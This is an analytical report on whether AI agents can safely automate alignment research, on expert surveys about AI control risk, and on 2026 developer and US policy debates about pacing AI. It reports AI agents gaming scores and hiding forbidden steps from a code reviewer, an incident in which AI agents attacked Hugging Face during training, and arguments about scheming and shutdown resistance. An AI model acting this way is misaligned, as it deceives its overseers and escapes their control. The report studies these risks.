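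Even papers that report their results accurately can together lead to the wrong conclusion if they share a mistaken assumption. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that Agent 5 is scheming, and ten papers each double the odds that it is not. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence either way. The chance of scheming is then about 5 per cent, some fifty times higher.

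Scientists have often believed wrong theories for a long time. In the nineteenth century most physicists accepted that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and they abandoned the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. That delay did little harm, but with a very capable AI, we might discover that a theory is wrong only through a disaster after deployment.

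Carlsmith takes some comfort from the fact that most people who build AI face similar problems of evaluation. If agents cheat or flatter their users, they will also slow down research on making AI more capable, and companies will pay well for a remedy. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* pointed out that people can eventually measure capabilities by something as plain as revenue, and can try again after a failure. Alignment depends on human judgement that may be faulty, and a failure may be permanent. If that is right, AI may speed up the creation of the problem more than its solution, which would leave less time for AI to help with alignment.

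### What 28 researchers could not match

The best evidence for the optimistic view comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), which tested whether teams of AI agents could reduce ten known failures in small open models. The failures included deception, revealing private information and sycophancy, which here meant giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

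Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before it saw any results. Another copy of Claude checked the code for rule-breaking. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. The agents could see one another's methods and scores.

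The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score)/(perfect score − old score).

A model that goes from 60 to 80 per cent honest answers has closed half the gap to 100 per cent. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the results, so they could not do well by solving one test and ignoring the rest. With three tests, the geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three results, so a method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on the third scores zero.

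The best methods reduced all ten failures, and they also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea for each of the seven, in about six hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

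The contest favored the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good the winning method is. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would appear about 8 points better than it was. This bias can't explain the whole result, because the winning methods also beat the untrained models on the unseen tests. Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. But the agents cost about $4 an hour to run and the researchers $150, so a developer can afford many attempts.

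Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 2.4 per cent of the 1,601 runs they monitored, and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others built training data to imitate the test, or hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. The cheating that the monitors caught broke rules that people could state in advance, so the figure does not show how much subtler cheating went undetected.

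In an early trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 examples, it brought the model close to the released version's scores on the same ten failures. That would save a developer a lot, but it doesn't show whether the training would work on other failures.

### Choosing what to work on

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested a part of research that has no such score. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety projects and asked ten researchers in the field to rate them. A model then had to pick which of two proposals the researchers preferred.

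The researchers found this hard too. Before they discussed the proposals, they agreed only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs on which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had given the two proposals scores out of five that were at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimated other researchers would agree 77 per cent of the time.

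The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60 per cent of the pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so even this score was only narrowly better than guessing. The weakest model scored about 41 per cent.

Some of the errors look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals sometimes changed a model's estimate by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although they were instructed not to. Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. A reader in the forum discussion of *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance, since the researchers spent perhaps ten minutes on each proposal and the models couldn't search the web.

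Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the best at general agentic tasks. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that, with a shortcut removed, scores have been falling over time, especially for OpenAI's models, which have dropped below chance. Greater ability therefore does not seem to bring agreement with safety researchers automatically.

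The success of Chen's agents doesn't show whether AI can make such judgements, because the agents hardly needed to. People had already chosen the ten failures and built the tests, so an agent with poor judgement could try a bad idea, see a low score and move on. This may also be why human ideas gave the agents no advantage. In the handover plan, somebody has to decide what all the evidence shows about the next agent, without a score to check that decision against.

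Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods that do well on them, and people refine the results. Developers could use this arrangement now, and it would free researchers to work on the harder questions, which they would still have to answer themselves.

The low scores on *TASTE* don't prove poor judgement either, because the test measures agreement with a small group of researchers who often disagreed among themselves. Zvi suggests that the models may have a different research philosophy. An AI with better judgement than the researchers would also disagree with them, and we can't use the test to tell such an AI from one that is wrong. People overseeing a late handover would have the same difficulty.

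## What do researchers, developers and governments now expect and plan?

The researchers who rated proposals for *TASTE* often disagreed about which safety project was better. In much larger surveys of AI researchers, most respondents in 2016 thought the control problem was less valuable to work on at that point than other problems in the field, but by 2023 respondents were evenly divided. In 2026, some of the people whose job is to solve the control problem said publicly that they had no plan for superintelligence, and developers and politicians began to argue about whether to slow AI development.

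### A poll about dates

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni published an article in MIT Technology Review called *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity*. He had asked 193 fellows of the AAAI when people would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, and 80 replied. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent thought it would never happen. Etzioni added the last two groups and concluded that 92.5 per cent thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

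But he had asked only about dates. A fellow who feared superintelligence and expected it in 2045 had to tick the same box as one who looked forward to it and expected it in 2500. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that experts were worried, and that the reasons for concern did not depend on superintelligence being close. The poll is better evidence of why waiting seemed safe, since three quarters of the fellows thought superintelligence would come, and nine in ten of those thought it was more than 25 years away.

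Etzioni meant his poll to correct an earlier one, which Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They sent a questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after high-level machine intelligence.

### Important, but not yet

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led several surveys that asked about the problem itself. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Her team put the same questions to more recent authors in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

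Respondents first read a short version of Russell's argument about machines with a badly chosen objective, which he compares to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". They then said how important and how hard this problem was, and how valuable working on it today was, compared to other problems in AI.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who took the survey | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
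| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Problem is more than moderately important | 39% | 58% | 54% |
| Problem is harder than others in AI | 33% | 57% | 57% |
| Less valuable to work on today | 63% | 40% | 30% |
| As valuable | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| More valuable | 8% | 27% | 31% |

The 2016 answers show how common deferral was. Seventy per cent of respondents thought the problem at least moderately important, while 63 per cent thought it less valuable to work on than other problems. At least 33 per cent (70 + 63 − 100) must therefore have held both views. By 2023 this minimum had fallen to 16 per cent.

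However, a respondent may call work on the problem "less valuable today" because they think nobody has a workable approach, not because they think it is too early. In the forum discussion *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, one reader argued that a problem is important only if people have a reasonable way to attack it, whatever its consequences. Respondents were also ranking the problem against the rest of AI research, which is a stricter test than asking whether anyone should work on it. In 2023, 70 per cent wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority, up from just under half in 2016, though the survey defined such research broadly, including work on making today's systems easier to interpret.

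The change is too large to be explained by sampling error. Even if only 100 people had answered the question in 2016, that year's figure of 63 per cent would have a margin of error of about 10 points, and 1,321 people answered in 2023. The 2023 survey also invited researchers who had published in six venues instead of two, but Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that this had no notable effect on opinion.

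Bias in who replied is harder to rule out, since 85 per cent of the people contacted in 2023 did not reply. If researchers who think the problem especially valuable to work on were twice as likely to take part as everyone else, the true share who think so in 2023 would be about 18 per cent instead of 31. Correcting for the same bias would reduce the 2016 figure from 8 to 4 per cent, so opinion would still have shifted considerably.

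Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey might have been biased towards alarmism. Grace, in *FAQ*, replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave the same median chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment as the whole group, 5 per cent. This is a good answer to the suspicion that worried people produced the result, but it means that many of the estimates come from people who had given the subject little thought.

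The estimates depend on the wording, too. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that future AI advances would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Another group, chosen at random, gave a median of 10 per cent when the question specified that the cause was people's inability to control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that the higher estimate could be due to chance, or that a vivid description made the event seem more probable. Much larger groups gave the same two medians in 2023, so chance is now the weaker explanation.

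People sometimes quote the 10 per cent figure without the wording of the survey question. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI says the median view among researchers surveyed by AI Impacts is something like a 10 per cent chance that AI "kills us all". In the 2023 survey, only the question about control had a median that high, and it also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power.

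### Tools and agents

Severin Field tried to find out what lies behind these differences. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), he emailed 1,090 people and 111 replied. Two thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers. They said how far they agreed with nine statements, including the two most familiar reasons for waiting:

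- 42 per cent agreed that AGI "is too far away to be worth worrying about", which is close to Ng's position.
- 35 per cent agreed that people can always just turn off AIs that behave badly.

Yet 77 per cent also agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 19 per cent must therefore have agreed with both this and the statement that AGI is too far away to worry about. They may have had other catastrophes in mind, or thought that somebody should be concerned, but not yet.

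Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to expect future systems to have no goals of their own, to trust that they can be switched off, and to want AGI soon. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect it to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Agreement with the statement about turning AIs off averaged 2.9 among academics and 1.3 among safety researchers, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

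The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the arguments. Sixty-three per cent of all respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that explains why a machine might resist being switched off. According to the paper's abstract, only 21 per cent had heard of it, which cannot be right if the remaining 37 per cent knew at least a little about it. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, so the link does not show that reading would change anyone's mind. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most from a single fellowship programme.

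To find out why people disagree about existential risk from AI, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into chains of premises. The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 of them optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The two sides seldom disagreed about present facts, and their disagreement came less from their values than from their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect.

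LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both think human extinction would be unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects gradual progress and countermeasures to new dangers, such as a personal AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages as a spam filter blocks junk. Yampolskiy thinks that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more, and that people would get no second chance. The method is limited because about three quarters of the conclusions rested partly on premises that no guest had stated, so the models had to supply them.

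### Newer surveys

Grace ran her survey again in 2024, but had not published the results by October 2025. According to Playtech's Romanian news article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a smaller survey from October 2026 by the publication Cybernews covered 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. Nearly 40 per cent wanted developers to slow down work on the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently describes the same survey, but reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop this work. In Grace's 2023 survey, 35 per cent preferred slower progress and 38 per cent faster.

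About 30 per cent of the Cybernews respondents found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. But 52 per cent thought AGI still required a fundamental breakthrough, and nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. With only 103 respondents, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the survey cannot show whether support for slowing down has grown since 2023.

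Surveys that let researchers name their own worries give a different impression. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which only 3 per cent named existential risk, though a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI. Grace points out that only 4 per cent of the researchers invited to that survey responded. The 3 per cent figure is compatible with Grace's results, because people can think a disaster has a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about something that is already happening.

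People who work on national security are almost as worried. Dozens of current and former officials put the chance that humans lose control of AI at 10 per cent or more, in a survey reported by DiMolfetta (2026) in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*. Nearly half of the respondents had served in the US Defense Department. In a survey on AI and national security described in IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a third of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control.

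### What developers and their critics say

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic and stayed there, agreed with the warning. Singh reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent and wrote, "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but was not clearly on track to solve the problem. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, Hubinger also considers the risk from present models low. These views are consistent, because a company can have reasonable control over its current systems without knowing how to control the ones it intends to build.

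The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that the industry had no remotely adequate plan for controlling superintelligent AI because it had convinced itself that it could work out how "on the fly" (quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*). The group expects superintelligence within one to ten years.

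This is a critic's description, and developers would put it differently. But OpenAI's November 2025 rule prohibits only the deployment of superintelligence that nobody can control, so a company could follow it and still build such a system. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in September 2026, when he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had established shared safety standards.

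Paul Christiano told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, told CBS News that an unrestrained race to build superintelligent robots would have well over a 50 per cent chance of ending in loss of control within a few decades.

Others think there is much more time. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said in the same CBS report that current systems were "nowhere near" people's general abilities. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought AI would need years, if not decades, to match the full range of human skills. Like Etzioni's poll, these views concern when superintelligence might arrive, not how anyone would control it. LeCun is less worried about losing control to AI than about a few companies controlling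 it. He told TVW that "capture and centralized control" was the biggest danger, because people will get most of their information through AI. Kokotajlo shares some of this concern. He thinks that even if the companies succeeded in controlling superintelligence, a tiny number of people would hold more power than anyone in history.

International bodies have been more cautious about probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that experts disagree greatly about how likely a loss of control is, but that managing the risk could require substantial preparation. A United Nations scientific panel considered the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. It concluded that people's success in stopping the attack did not guarantee that they could keep control of more capable systems, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who could halt frontier AI.

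### Paying for time

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI research. Governments would need such tools to enforce a rule that companies show they can control a system before building it, but the signatories did not ask for that rule.

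Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed that it was time to pace AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei set out what a law should require of the leading developers:

- compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies;
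- a government power to block risky training;
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

The power to block training comes closest to making developers demonstrate control first, though much would depend on what the government counted as risky. The waiting period, by contrast, ends on a fixed date even if nobody has learned anything by then. Amodei opposes a general pause.

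A single wait would give researchers little extra time. In the earlier example of a 15-year research programme, each extra year adds 4 percentage points to the chance of finishing in time, so a delay of 90 days adds about 1 point. If ten generations of models each brought a wait of 60 to 90 days, the total of 20 to 30 months would add 7 to 10 points. This calculation leaves out any benefit from having each new model to study during the wait.

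Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, and other companies have not promised a similar delay. The delay may still help Anthropic, because its safety team gets the full six weeks.

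Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman described this difficulty in their model of a race. A front-runner with a lead of only a few months may lose most of it by waiting 90 days alone. A law would remove that disadvantage among the companies it covers, but not relative to companies abroad.

Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was using regulation for its own benefit. The objection has some force, because large companies can afford to comply with rules that small ones cannot. A $20 million compliance bill is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year, but it could ruin a start-up. But Amodei's proposals are for companies at the frontier, and Anthropic would be among the first to have its training blocked or its next model delayed. Even an entirely selfish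 motive would not show whether the rules would make AI easier to control.

### Bans, permits and voluntary checks

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, has made the clearest demand for control before building. Its statement, whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. This puts the burden of proof on the builders. The statement does not specify who would decide when scientists had reached consensus, and the surveys suggest that reaching it might take a very long time.

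In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, the bill would permanently ban AI that can surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut it down. It would also halt the development of "advanced" AI until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. A permanent ban goes further than requiring proof of control, since no proof would lift it. But if a system has to meet both parts of the definition, the ban might not cover a superintelligence that people could reliably switch off. Someone would then have to judge whether a system would resist shutdown before it was built, and no existing test can determine that. Work on other advanced AI could resume once the rules existed, whether or not they required a method of control.

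Trump rejected a ban, arguing that America should lead the AI race, according to The Blaze. His administration relies on a voluntary arrangement in which developers let US intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release, TVW reports. It requires nothing of companies before they build a model. Trump has also signed executive orders to limit state regulation of AI.

American voters seem more willing to stop, though how willing depends on the question. After the pollster Data for Progress described the Sanders and Casar bill to more than 1,300 likely voters, 68 per cent supported it and 25 per cent opposed it. The Blaze reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults a few days later, in which 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development and 31 per cent wanted it to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.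 Some of the bill's supporters may have liked the promise of a regulator more than the ban.

By early December members of Congress had put forward three other major proposals, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the publication Transformer, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what they ask of developers:

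- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Approval before release can come too late for AI. A medicine does nothing until a patient takes it, but an AI system can act while its developer is still training or testing it. A release permit would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because they did so during internal training and evaluations. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could in principle detect such attacks earlier, and its limits on growth could give researchers more time. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, half of the three years in which Christiano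 sees a high risk of takeover.
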